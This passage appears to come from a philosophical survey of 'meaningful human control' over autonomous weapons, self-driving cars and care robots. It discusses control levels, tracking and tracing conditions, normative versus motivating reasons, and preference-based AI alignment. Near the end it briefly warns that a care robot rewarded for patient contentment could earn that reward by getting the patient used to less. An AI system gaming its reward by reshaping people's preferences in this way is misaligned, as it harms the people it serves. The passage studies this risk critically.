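To know that she has this control, the commander must be confident that the battlefield resembles the one she had in mind when she gave the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that she can be in many cases. The Israeli Harpy NG, for instance, can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to attack. The only radar might be on an empty hillside when she launches the Harpy, but the enemy might move it next to a school a few hours later. If the Harpy then destroys the radar and kills children, she can plausibly say that she could not have known this would happen. It may then be impossible to convict anyone of a war crime. They argue that making the state pay compensation would not solve this,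 because compensation serves a different purpose from punishing individuals.

### Different rules for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject both extremes because each applies the same rule to every weapon. Control only at the planning stage might be enough for a fixed military target that people have already identified, but not for targets that a weapon finds along the way. A ban on all autonomy would prohibit systems that few people object to, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. They propose that control over any weapon should preserve three roles for humans, and that how much control this takes should depend on the weapon and its use.

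As a *fail-safe actor*, a person prevents a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive damage. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this role will be necessary even if machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, because machines make different ones. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person in the loop might easily catch such an error. As an *accountability attractor*, a person has enough control for a court to convict her fairly if the weapon does something that would be a war crime. As a *moral agency enactor*, she ensures that a machine does not make decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

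How much control these roles require depends on the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish five levels of control, adapted from Sharkey's.

| Level | What the person and the program do | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | The program suggests targets and a person chooses | Always |
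| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreement between states, for targets planned in advance, or for human targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | The program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can override it | By agreement between states, for purely defensive use against objects such as missiles |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never, unless the limits of time and place are so tight that the choice of target is really a person's |

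This scheme allows only the top two levels of control unless states have agreed on an exception. One attraction of this default is that uncertainty about a new weapon counts in favour of more control. But states disagree about autonomous weapons, and they would have to negotiate every exception.

The fourth level also raises a puzzle, because supervisors have the least time to react in missile defence, and Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves warn that supervising a machine that works at superhuman speed can leave only an illusion of control. If it is still acceptable to let a system like Iron Dome fire by itself, that is probably mainly because it shoots only at rockets and shells. People made it safer by restricting its targets beforehand, and the supervisor's veto may add little. This suggests that some control exercised in advance is meaningful after all.

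### Carrying out a decision that people have already made

Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses of advance control. Humans must make all the moral decisions, but a machine may carry out one that a human has already made. A guided torpedo does not decide anything when it hits the ship it was fired at, because people decided to attack that ship when they launched the torpedo. It is harder to say this of a naval mine programmed to explode when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, and harder still of an unmanned vessel programmed to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary and leave experts to judge whether a machine has some freedom in interpreting its instructions.

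This rule is appealing because people can think carefully about moral decisions they make in advance, but they also know less about the circumstances. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and using real-time control for last-minute adjustments. They add that designers must not give people impossible tasks. If a car on a motorway suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult situation, she may only become a scapegoat for the car's faults.

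One problem for the rule is its definition of a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, including safety and privacy. A car's decision about how hard to brake affects safety, so the rule seems to forbid automatic braking unless the engineers made the decision when they wrote the software. That is plausibly what happened with the Tempe car, since people at Uber chose the one-second delay. But if a car has learned when to brake from thousands of examples, it may not be following any rule that a person chose, and it is hard to say whose decision it is carrying out.

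Devitt proposes that commanders write their decisions down in an *advance control directive*, which would govern a machine while it is out of contact or working too fast for people to follow. It would describe the machine and its vulnerabilities, the conditions it is fit for and the missions it may carry out. It would also state the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the machine must keep. Devitt's examples include rules for torpedoes, cyber defences and robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

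Before signing, the commander would rehearse with lawyers, engineers and other experts in simulations that run at a human pace. The simulations would slow down a cyber defence system so that she could work through each decision, and speed up an underwater surveillance vehicle that might do nothing of interest for weeks. Rehearsal has an advantage over supervision during the mission, when she might be overwhelmed or bored. It also offers a way to meet the tracing condition, because the person who signs has studied the machine and knows she will have to answer for it.

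These directives are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt admits that advance care directives have a poor record. They have some benefits, for example for patients with dementia, but a lot of evidence suggests that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter. How a patient's condition will change near the end of life is very hard to predict, and war is about as hard to predict. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions that people can plan for and will not change their minds.

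A patient's directive has authority because it concerns her own body and she has consented to what it says, whereas an advance control directive mostly concerns other people, who have not consented. The control directive can show that a commander thought carefully before exposing them to a risk, but it cannot give her the right to do so.

### Extending the will or handing it over

Wood goes further than these proposals and argues that people can have meaningful control over a system that nobody can guide or stop after launch, as long as it extends the will of the person who deploys it. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user would keep it away from farms and construction sites, launch it at night when civilian drivers are at home, and set it to switch itself off after an hour. She could also require several sensors to agree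 before it fires. These limits make the weapon's behaviour predictable enough for her to carry out her intentions through it.

If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says, its user still had control of it, just as a soldier who throws a grenade controls the grenade but not where every fragment goes. Few people think firing long-range artillery is always wrong, although the gunner cannot call back a shell. If control required being able to intervene until the last moment, gunners would not have it either.

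The comparison with artillery is fair for short missions in places the user knows well. It is less convincing for missions lasting several hours, during which a night shift might start work at a construction site. Wood accepts that greater distances in time and space call for more precautions. The argument also depends on users acting in good faith and understanding their weapons. It excludes machines that keep learning after release, so it would not cover Matthias's Mars vehicle, which learned from the terrain as it travelled.

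Wood also rejects the idea that a system must track moral reasons. Suppose a man's thermostat learns to keep his office at a temperature that feels right to him. He puts on a thick sweater, the thermostat lowers the heating, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition falls ill. Wood says the man had control of the thermostat throughout but forgot about his colleague.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the tracking condition applies to the man and the thermostat together, which failed to respond to the colleague's illness. We can blame the man for forgetting on either view, but the difference matters more to a designer. The designer has nothing to improve if control just means that the thermostat carries out its owner's wishes, but should consider a thermostat that takes account of other people in the room if control means responding to the relevant moral reasons.

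Wood contrasts will-extending systems with *will-offloading* ones, to which people hand over their judgment. The main example is software that recommends targets to a human operator, who makes the final decision. Because she sees the recommendation first, it shapes how she thinks about the case, and she may come to trust the software more than herself. She could approve every attack and still have less control than someone who launched an autonomous weapon after careful planning. This is an important challenge to Asaro, although he could reply that such an operator is not really deliberating.

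The distinction applies better to ways of using a system than to systems themselves, though Wood accepts that design and training make a difference. A radiologist who studies a scan before looking at a program's diagnosis is using the program to extend her judgment. A colleague who just accepts the diagnosis has handed over his judgment, and so has someone who deploys an autonomous weapon with the manufacturer's default settings without thinking about them.

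### Facts, and what control is for

These writers sometimes disagree because they mean different things by "meaningful human control". The human could be the designer, the operator or a government that decides where a machine may be used. It could even be someone the machine affects, such as a pedestrian who wants to know whether a car has detected her before she crosses. These people might control a system's training data, its inputs, its outputs or the places where it operates. Asaro wants an operator to control each output of a weapon, whereas Wood wants whoever deploys it to control the conditions of its use, and someone could have either kind of control without the other.

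Other disagreements are about facts, such as how long after launch the commander's assumptions stay true, whether she can learn enough about a weapon to predict its mistakes, and whether a person who had to approve each attack would notice an error in time. The answers will differ for an anti-missile gun, a weapon that circles for nine hours and a car on a mapped route, and evidence about each could change minds on both sides.

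Some disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If a weapon never mistook its target, and the commander who launched it understood it completely and would stand trial for anything it did, Wood would have no reason to think that control was missing. Asaro would still object if the weapon chose which soldiers to kill, because no human had considered whether killing each of them was legitimate. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably object too, since they want humans to make life-and-death decisions even when safety and accountability are assured. They see control partly as a way of respecting the person being attacked.

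Respect of this kind seems to matter less for most civilian machines. It would be strange for a cyclist to feel insulted that nobody had approved a car's braking for her, because the braking involves no judgment about whether she deserves to live. She has much more reason to care whether the car will stop and whether someone will answer for it if it doesn't. But when a program decides which patients receive a scarce treatment, a patient who is refused might reasonably want a person to have considered her case, even if the program is usually right.

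## Which kind of reason should the system track?

The word "reason" covers both a driver's immediate wish to turn right and her wish to do well in her career. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a car steering right on a motorway. The driver wants to take the exit, but she also wants to go home and get to bed early so that she is rested for work the next day. All of these reasons explain the same movement, and a designer has to know which of them the car should follow.

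### From steering right to getting home safely

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons on a *proximity scale*, according to how closely they influence what a system does. Simple intentions, such as braking or steering right, are at the proximal end. Plans, such as getting home safely, are more distal, and the values and norms of a society are more distal still. Distal reasons are usually more complex and affect the system only through more proximal ones, as when a plan to go home leads to dozens of turns and lane changes. The scale depends only on this order, not on the delay in seconds, so someone on Earth who wants to steer a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a proximal intention even though the vehicle will respond about 14 minutes later.

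The scale draws on the philosophy of action, in which Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Bratman studied how intentions fit into larger plans. People can have a distal reason without any proximal ones. For example, a taxi passenger wants to reach the station but usually has no view about when the driver should brake. Proximal and distal reasons also tend to come from different people. The driver has most of the proximal reasons, while a government's reasons are distal and affect the car through traffic law.

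A car can respond well to a driver's proximal reasons but badly to his distal ones. In 2016, a Tesla Model S driving on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road, and its driver died in the collision. If only his proximal intentions mattered, the car was under his control, because it took over the driving when he wanted it to and would have slowed if he had pressed the brake. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not carry out that plan without him. It missed the lorry, and when he ignored its repeated warnings to pay attention, it had no fallback, such as slowing down gradually and stopping in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control, because a car that stops itself when the driver is not responding serves his plan better than one that waits for him.

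They also sketch a rule for an imaginary car that can recognise all these reasons:

1. set aside every reason that conflicts with a more distal one;
2. of the reasons that are left, follow the most proximal.

Two stories illustrate the rule. Lucy, who dislikes automation, is driving herself home in thick fog. She is heading straight for a wrecked car when her own car swerves around it, because her intention to go straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck with his autopilot on and tries to accelerate past because he does not feel like helping. His car takes control, pulls over and tells him to get out and offer help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than any of his plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio are not necessarily recommending cars like John's, and they say a different rule could give drivers more freedom.

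The rule gives priority to more distal reasons, but a reason's distance from the car's behaviour is weak evidence of whether it is a good one. Suppose a driver briefly crosses a solid white line to give a wobbling cyclist more room. If the traffic code has no exception for this, her intention conflicts with a more distal norm, so under the rule the car should overrule her, even though she may well be right.

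### Acting on a mistake

Veluwenkamp objects that most of the items on the scale are intentions, plans, goals, values and norms rather than reasons, and that someone's intentions can conflict with the reasons she has. He notes that Calvert and colleagues, writing about truck convoys, use "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour, and that Umbrello defines the word in nearly the same way in a paper on smart homes. These definitions fit motivating reasons, or intentions based on them, but Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons.

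His example of the difference is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it is going to rain and does not want to get wet. This belief and desire are her motivating reason. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella, even if her decision seemed sensible.

Alida is mistaken about the weather, but people can also be mistaken about what counts as a reason for what. Veluwenkamp's example is someone who fails to see that rain is a reason to take an umbrella. But she has a normative reason without a motivating one, and he needs an example of the reverse. A better example is a driver who thinks a cyclist's slowness is a reason to pass close to her. A car that tracked motivating reasons would inherit both kinds of mistake from its driver.

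Veluwenkamp argues that motivating and normative reasons both occur at every point on the scale from proximal to distal. He was replying to one of the writers he criticises, who had suggested to him that proximal reasons are the motivating ones and distal reasons the normative ones. Baum and colleagues agree that the two distinctions are independent, so all four combinations could occur in Lucy's drive home.

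| | Motivating reason | Normative reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal | She believes the lane is clear and wants to go straight on | There is a wreck in the lane, which counts in favour of swerving |
| Distal | She believes she can drive home safely and wants to sleep in her own bed | The fog makes the trip dangerous to other people, which counts in favour of staying where she is |

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can explain why the car should swerve by appealing to Lucy's plan to get home safely. But if she were so angry that she wanted to hit the wreck, the people inside it would still be a reason for the car to swerve. To explain this, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would have to appeal to someone else's reasons, such as those of the legislators who made dangerous driving illegal. On the normative reading, the danger to the people in the wreck is enough to explain why the car should swerve.

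Veluwenkamp's main argument is based on what theories of responsibility are meant to explain. Someone with an irresistible addiction takes a drug because she wants a high and believes the drug will provide it, so she acts on motivating reasons. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, she would be in control of her drug-taking, and so would hypnotised people be in control of their actions, which their beliefs and desires also produce. Philosophers such as Fischer and Ravizza want to explain why the addict is not in control, and the explanation is that she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. Veluwenkamp infers that these theories must be about normative reasons, and that an account of meaningful human control must be too if it relies on them for its plausibility.

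The argument is convincing but conditional. Someone could defend the motivating reading on other grounds, for instance that people should be able to make their own machines do what they want. *Reason internalists* could also resist the argument. They hold that a person's normative reasons always depend in some way on her motivations, so a cruel person who has no wish to be kind may have no reason to be kind. Some internalists avoid this conclusion by saying that everyone would have the same motivations under ideal conditions. Veluwenkamp answers that a system should then track those ideal motivations rather than people's actual ones. If internalists accept the conclusion about the cruel person, he says, his argument has at least exposed a hidden assumption.

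### What difference it makes to a design

Engineers cannot consult normative reasons directly and have to rely on what somebody believes about them, so in practice a car built on the normative reading will also reflect people's opinions. The readings still differ in what counts as a fault. Wood's office thermostat counts as faulty only on the normative reading, because the visiting colleague's medical condition was a reason to keep the room warm whether or not the owner remembered it. Veluwenkamp corrects Umbrello on the same point. Umbrello wants a smart heating system to vary with a person's moral *reasoning*, but Veluwenkamp says it should vary with her reasons, which match her reasoning only if she reasons well.

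On the normative reading, designers should still consider what people want. Lucy's wish to go home is normally a good reason for her car to take her there, and a passenger's carsickness is a good reason to take bends gently. In most ordinary driving, a car designed on either reading would behave the same way. The behaviour would differ when what someone wants rests on a mistake or would wrong somebody else.

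Engineering papers still use the motivating reading. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes the tracking condition as alignment with the moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons of relevant people such as the driver. For example, if the driver has a reason to change lanes smoothly, the car should do so in a way that *she* considers smooth. Her judgement is a reasonable standard for comfort, but a poor one for how close to pass a cyclist. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarises tracking as recognising and carrying out human moral intentions, although it adds that a design must reflect relevant principles, norms and values. *CARE-Drive* (2026) is closer to Veluwenkamp in its wording. It proposes a way to test whether driving decisions made by vision-language models, which process images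 and text together, respond systematically to the human reasons that *justify* a decision.

Kozlovski mentions the distinction between normative and motivating reasons but leaves open which kind a system should track. His examples suggest that it should track normative reasons. In one, a passenger wants to be home in time for a football match and would happily ignore a stop sign that many drivers overlook. Kozlovski says the car should obey the traffic laws as well as track the passenger's habits. He also thinks that if an owner wants to cause a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane, the car could rightly ignore that goal. To decide which of the owner's goals to ignore, a designer needs some standard other than what the owner wants, and normative reasons would provide one.

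### The commander who breaks the law knowingly

The two readings disagree about a case in the 2018 paper. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict but uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, to gain a military advantage. They hold that she is clearly culpable and that the weapon is under meaningful human control. The tracing condition is met because she understands the weapon and its effects. They say that the tracking condition is also met, because the weapon responds to her "(wrong) relevant moral reasons" and to the battlefield features she wants it to respond to.

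This defence fails on the normative reading. If there are civilians in the target area, their presence is a reason not to attack, whatever the commander thinks, and the weapon does not respond to it. The weapon does respond to her aims, but these are motivating reasons. The military advantage may be a genuine reason to attack, but a weapon that responds to it and ignores every reason against attacking has not tracked the relevant moral reasons.

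The original verdict also has an odd consequence for designers. Suppose a second commander uses the same weapon in the same place and it kills the same people, but she cares about civilians and wrongly believed the weapon could tell them from soldiers. The weapon does not do what she wanted, so it fails to track even her motivating reasons. The verdict then implies that the weapon was under meaningful human control when the commander who did not care about civilians used it, but not when she did. This might be a sensible way to decide which of them to blame, but it seems wrong that an engineer could satisfy the tracking condition by finding a customer who cares less about civilians.

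One way to explain why the first commander is responsible, even if the weapon does not track normative reasons, is to treat her and the weapon as a single system. Fischer and Ravizza require only that a person's way of deciding be *able* to respond to reasons, and hers was. She could see that civilians would die and could have called off the attack, but chose not to. Before the launch, the system could therefore respond to normative reasons through her. If she cannot recall the weapon, this ability ends with the launch. If a bus full of refugees then drives into the area, her responsibility for their deaths would trace back to her decision to launch, as in the case of the drunk driver.

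This answer keeps the verdict but makes the tracking condition too easy to meet. An ordinary bomb would meet it, as long as a sane person who understood the bomb decided to drop it. Alternatively, the condition could require the weapon to adjust to the presence of civilians after launch. It would then rule out many bad weapons, including this one, but the commander would still be responsible for what she did with it. On either answer, the tracking condition does little to explain why she is responsible.

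### If everyone has the same reasons

Veluwenkamp's second argument also separates tracking from responsibility. It has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in determining who is responsible.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this role.

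He concludes that the account, as its supporters originally defended it, is incompatible with moral theories on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

A reason is *agent-neutral* if we can state it without referring to the person who has it, and *agent-relative* if we cannot. Suppose Anna has a reason to visit her mother. If the reason is that this is *her* mother, it is agent-relative, and a stranger does not share it. If the reason is that the visit would make someone happy, it is agent-neutral, and Anna would have just as strong a reason to visit someone else who would enjoy it as much. Classical utilitarians, who think we should always do what produces the most happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Many of their opponents disagree, and may say, for example, that Anna has a reason not to steal even if her not stealing would lead other people to steal more.

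Veluwenkamp supports the first premise with Sparrow's worry about responsibility in war. This worry combines two questions, whether the appropriate person is responsible for a death and whether we can know who that person is. Suppose someone defined meaningful human control as always choosing the option with the fewest casualties. A drone could meet this definition and still kill someone unjustly, and the definition would not help us find out who is responsible for the death.

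For the second premise, Veluwenkamp quotes the account's supporters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying whose reasons a system responds to helps determine who controls it. Calvert and colleagues say that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. Veluwenkamp finds this idea attractive because it can connect a person to an action without a direct causal link.

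The car behind the cyclist illustrates the third premise most clearly. Overtaking now would injure her, which gives the driver a reason to want the car to wait. On a utilitarian view, it gives the designer and the regulator the same reason. The car therefore tracks the reasons of all three if it waits and of none if it hits her, so we can't tell from its responsiveness which of them is responsible.

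A utilitarian might reply that these people still have reasons to do different things, since the driver can brake, the designer can improve the sensors and the regulator can withdraw the car's permit. This is true, but it identifies people by what they could do about the danger, which we would need to know even if the car tracked no reasons.

### Three ways out

One could avoid the conclusion by denying that all reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp objects that this would commit anyone who uses the account to rejecting a popular family of moral theories. It also might not help much. Suppose the driver and the designer each have an agent-relative duty not to injure anyone themselves. A car that waits behind the cyclist serves both duties equally well. The reasons could single someone out only if they differed from person to person, as the duties that come with particular jobs often do.

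Baum and colleagues develop this idea in a reply to Veluwenkamp. They discuss AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as handling correspondence for the head of a research group. Such an agent should keep unpublished work confidential because her institution has a confidentiality policy, and it should make time for students because she supervises them. These reasons enter the agent's instructions through her roles, even though everyone may have some reason to respect confidentiality. The reasons it tracks are therefore agent-relative, and Baum and colleagues say that tracking them attributes responsibility to her. They accept that this limits the account to cases where somebody occupies such a role.

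The reply works best when one person sets the terms on which a machine acts. But most narrow systems involve many people, and some reasons are part of all their jobs. In the Tempe case, the operator, the engineers and the managers all had a professional reason to keep the car from hitting pedestrians. Their more specific duties do help distinguish them, since it was the operator's job to watch the road but not to choose the length of the braking delay. However, we could use those duties to assign responsibility without asking what the car tracked. Baum and colleagues themselves base a person's answerability on her earlier opportunity to take precautions, which is closer to tracing.

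Another solution is for the system to track motivating reasons after all. These belong to particular people even if utilitarianism is true. Veluwenkamp explains this by saying that they are mental states, which is disputable. *All Reasons Are Fundamentally for Attitudes* (McHugh and Way, 2022) defines them as the considerations in light of which people respond. But a consideration in light of which Anna acts is still tied to Anna, so motivating reasons belong to particular people on either definition. However, if the system tracks motivating reasons, the account can no longer draw support from theories of individual responsibility. It could also give unfair results. A driver whose car nearly always did what she intended would bear nearly all the responsibility for it, even if the manufacturer had never told her about a serious fault.

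Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the second premise. The tracking condition would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible. This view handles the case of the two commanders well. The weapon fails the tracking condition in both cases because it ignores civilians. The first commander is responsible because she knew it would ignore them. The second may not be responsible, depending on whether she ought to have known better and who gave her the wrong information.

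The proposal relies heavily on the tracing condition, which does not yet require the responsible person to have any power to change or stop the system. Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control as the kind of control that makes someone morally responsible. If tracking has no important role in making anyone responsible, it is also unclear why it should be a condition of such control.

His later work suggests an answer. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent and distracts from control gaps, in which an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly proposes replacing the concept with two others, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. If meaningful human control is meant to close control gaps as well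 as to identify who must answer for a harm, the tracking condition has a purpose beyond assigning responsibility. For example, people ought to have control over the danger posed by a car that cannot respond to someone crossing mid-block, even if everyone already knows who would be to blame for a collision.

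## Why values and norms rather than preferences?

Engineers who want a machine to track normative reasons have to start with something they can observe or write down, and people's choices are the easiest to observe. A car could record how its passengers like to take bends, and a care robot could record which of two washing routines a patient picks. Each machine could then try to give people more of what they prefer. Much AI research works this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the preferentist approach and argues against it. Alignment aims to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, and the paper objects that researchers often treat values and preferences as the same thing.

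### The case for preferences

People's choices are evidence of their preferences. If a passenger keeps choosing the scenic route over the motorway, she probably prefers it, whatever she might say in a survey. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a *revealed preference*.

Preferences also suit computers, because under certain conditions a single number for each option can represent them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this is possible for anyone whose preferences obey four axioms:

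1. *Completeness*: for any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
3. *Continuity*: her preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities of the outcomes.
4. *Independence*: her preference between A and B stays the same if both come with the same chance of some third outcome.

The numbers form a *utility function*, and the person acts as if she were maximizing expected utility. A machine given this function can compare options she has never considered.

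The remaining attraction of preferences is moral. A designer who builds her own idea of a good journey into a car imposes it on every passenger. If the car learns from its passengers instead, it takes bends gently for a nervous passenger and briskly for an impatient one, and neither has to justify the preference. This matters even more in care, where staff have often overruled patients for what they believed was the patients' own good.

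### Learning a reward from choices

Suppose a car offers a passenger a gentle and a brisk way of taking bends. She usually picks the gentle one, but not always. To allow for such inconsistency, researchers often assume *Boltzmann rationality*, on which the probability that she picks an option is proportional to

exp(β × the option's expected utility).

The number β measures how reliably she picks the option she likes more. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to always choosing that option. With two options, the odds depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. If she picks the gentle style 73 times out of 100, this product is about 1, and if she picks it 95 times, it is about 3. We cannot infer the two factors separately from her choices, because a strong preference with careless choosing can produce the same results as a weak preference with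 careful choosing.

A program can estimate a *reward function* from many such choices. This function assigns a number to each action the car might take in each situation, and the car then searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the function from behaviour, such as recordings of someone driving. Reinforcement learning from human feedback estimates it from people's comparisons of pairs of outputs.

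Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern. Under this assumption, a driver who brakes late every evening because she is tired will seem to enjoy braking late. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices they have thought about for longer. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because too many explanations fit the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that someone is trying to satisfy her preferences as little as possible.

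Many defenders of preferences would therefore have a machine follow *informed preferences*, meaning what a person would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. The driver who pulls out because she wrongly believes that the cyclist ahead is about to turn off reveals a preference to overtake, but her informed preference is to wait. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes revealed from informed preferences as possible goals for AI, alongside instructions, intentions, interests and values. He proposes that a system should do what it morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it.

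### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. A ranking of two options can mean that a person tends to choose one, likes it more or judges it better overall, but it does not show the person's reasons in any of these cases.

The reasons behind a preference matter when a machine has to act in a new situation. Two patients might both prefer their care robot to leave the room while they dress, one to avoid being seen and the other to avoid the noise of its motor. If the manufacturer then released a silent model that stayed in the room with its cameras on, the second patient would welcome it and the first would object. A program that had learned only from their identical choices could not predict this difference, but a nurse who had asked for their reasons could.

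*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) makes a similar point about people who create art with AI. A system may have learned that someone used to like blue without responding to her reason for using blue in this work. Cao considers this a failure of meaningful human control, because accurately predicting past preferences is different from responding to present reasons.

Some of what people care about is also hard to write as a reward. A reward function usually scores each moment by the current state of the world and the action the machine takes. If a care robot promises a patient that it will be back at three o'clock and isn't, it has broken its promise, but the room looks the same as it would if no promise had been made. Engineers can fix this by adding the promise to the description of the state, but they first have to know that promises matter, and they may not be able to learn that from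 a list of the patient's past choices.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a richer model of human decisions, in three stages. People first *evaluate* the options separately under each value, such as privacy or health. They then *commensurate* the values, weighing them against each other as far as they can in that context. Finally, they *decide*. Although this is a model of people and not a blueprint for machines, it shows that a ranking of the options is the output of the second stage. A program given only the ranking has to guess the separate evaluations behind it.

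The format in which a machine accepts preferences can also exclude some people's preferences altogether. A program that helps to plan treatment might let patients rank survival against side effects but have no field for a patient who cares a great deal about staying well enough to look after her husband. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) offer a reason to see this as a failure of control as well as an inconvenience. They argue that epistemic injustice, the wrong of unfairly discounting what someone knows or is trying to say, depends on unequal power, and that people can achieve meaningful human control over medical AI only by addressing this inequality in how they develop and use it. On that view, the patient's problem started when somebody decided which preferences the program would accept, presumably without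 giving her a say.

Hummel (2026) argues in *Privilege Under Review* that this kind of criticism needs better evidence. Without support for the assumptions behind the charge, he says, there may be no injustice. He also doubts that epistemic injustice is always a decisive objection, or always in tension with meaningful human control. A missing field on a form is indeed weak evidence of injustice if a doctor also reads the patient's own words, but it is stronger evidence if the program's ranking decides the treatment.

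### Misinformed, harmful and adapted preferences

Even a complete and accurate record of someone's preferences may be a poor guide to what a machine should do. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, gives two standard reasons to doubt that satisfying people's preferences makes their lives go better: people can be misinformed, and they can adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) raise similar doubts about recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show people. They say researchers usually describe these systems as estimating what users prefer and using those estimates to recommend things that are good for them. They argue that the systems lack a coherent normative foundation.

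Informed preferences are meant to deal with misinformation, but they do much less about preferences that harm other people. A driver who enjoys frightening cyclists may fully understand what he is doing. Expected utility theory gives no grounds for objecting to his preference, because it concerns how to satisfy preferences, not which ones to have.

Adapted preferences are harder to correct than preferences based on false beliefs. Consider a care home resident whose carers have walked in without knocking for ten years. When a robot arrives and offers to knock, she says she would rather it didn't bother. She has stopped wanting privacy because she could not have it. She has no false beliefs about knocking, so more information won't make her want privacy again. A robot that learned from her preference would enter without knocking, continuing the practice that produced that preference.

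Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system built to satisfy people's current preferences may end up changing them. If a care robot is rewarded when a patient is content, it could earn that reward by helping her, but also by getting her used to less.

These cases weaken the moral argument for preferences but don't destroy it. The designer who defers to the resident avoids imposing her own ideal of privacy, but accepts what the carers imposed. Somebody also has to decide which options a machine offers and which choices it counts as evidence. The designers of the car with two ways of taking bends, for example, have already ruled out a third. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that no technology used on a large scale is neutral between values, because it always makes some outcomes more likely than others.

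### Two plans for a care robot

Another objection to utility functions applies even when nobody is misinformed, cruel or oppressed. Sometimes two options are good in such different ways that a person thinks neither is better, yet they are not equally good. Philosophers call these values *incommensurable*, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the result a *preferential gap*.

Suppose a care robot can wash a patient quickly with its cameras on or more slowly by touch.

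| Plan | Time | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | On |
| A+ | 18 minutes | On |
| B | 30 minutes | Off |

The patient dislikes lying in cold water and being filmed, and after thinking about it, she has no preference between A and B. She prefers A+ to A because it is the same plan with two minutes less in the water. But saving two minutes is not enough for her to choose between the cold water and the cameras, so she has no preference between A+ and B either.

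No utility function can represent these preferences if a higher number always means that she prefers the plan and equal numbers mean that she does not prefer either. The proof is short:

1. She prefers neither A nor B, so their utilities must be equal.
2. She prefers A+ to A, so A+ must have a higher utility than A.
3. A+ then also has a higher utility than B, so she must prefer A+ to B.
4. She does not prefer A+ to B, which is a contradiction.

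The mistake would have practical effects. If the manufacturer gave A and B equal utilities, the robot would pick between them at random. If a software update then made the faster plan two minutes quicker, the robot would always wash patients with its cameras on, even though no patient had changed her mind about privacy.

A utility function can't represent the patient's preferences even if we assume that she ignores small differences. We could say that she prefers one plan to another only if its utility is higher by more than some threshold. With a threshold of 1, the table fits utilities of 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.5 for A+. But no utilities fit once we add a plan B+, which is B with the microphone off. She prefers B+ to B, but not to A. A+ beats A by more than the threshold but doesn't beat B by that much, so B must have a higher utility than A. By the same reasoning about B+, A must have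 a higher utility than B, which is a contradiction.

A range of exchange rates fits better than a single number. The patient may feel that privacy is worth 5 to 15 extra minutes in the water, without being able to say exactly how many. The robot could treat a plan as better only if it is better at every rate in the range. B takes 10 minutes longer than A and 12 minutes longer than A+, so she has no preference in either case. If engineers cut the faster plan to 14 minutes, B would take 16 minutes longer, and the faster plan would be better at every rate. When neither plan is better at every rate, the robot should probably ask her.

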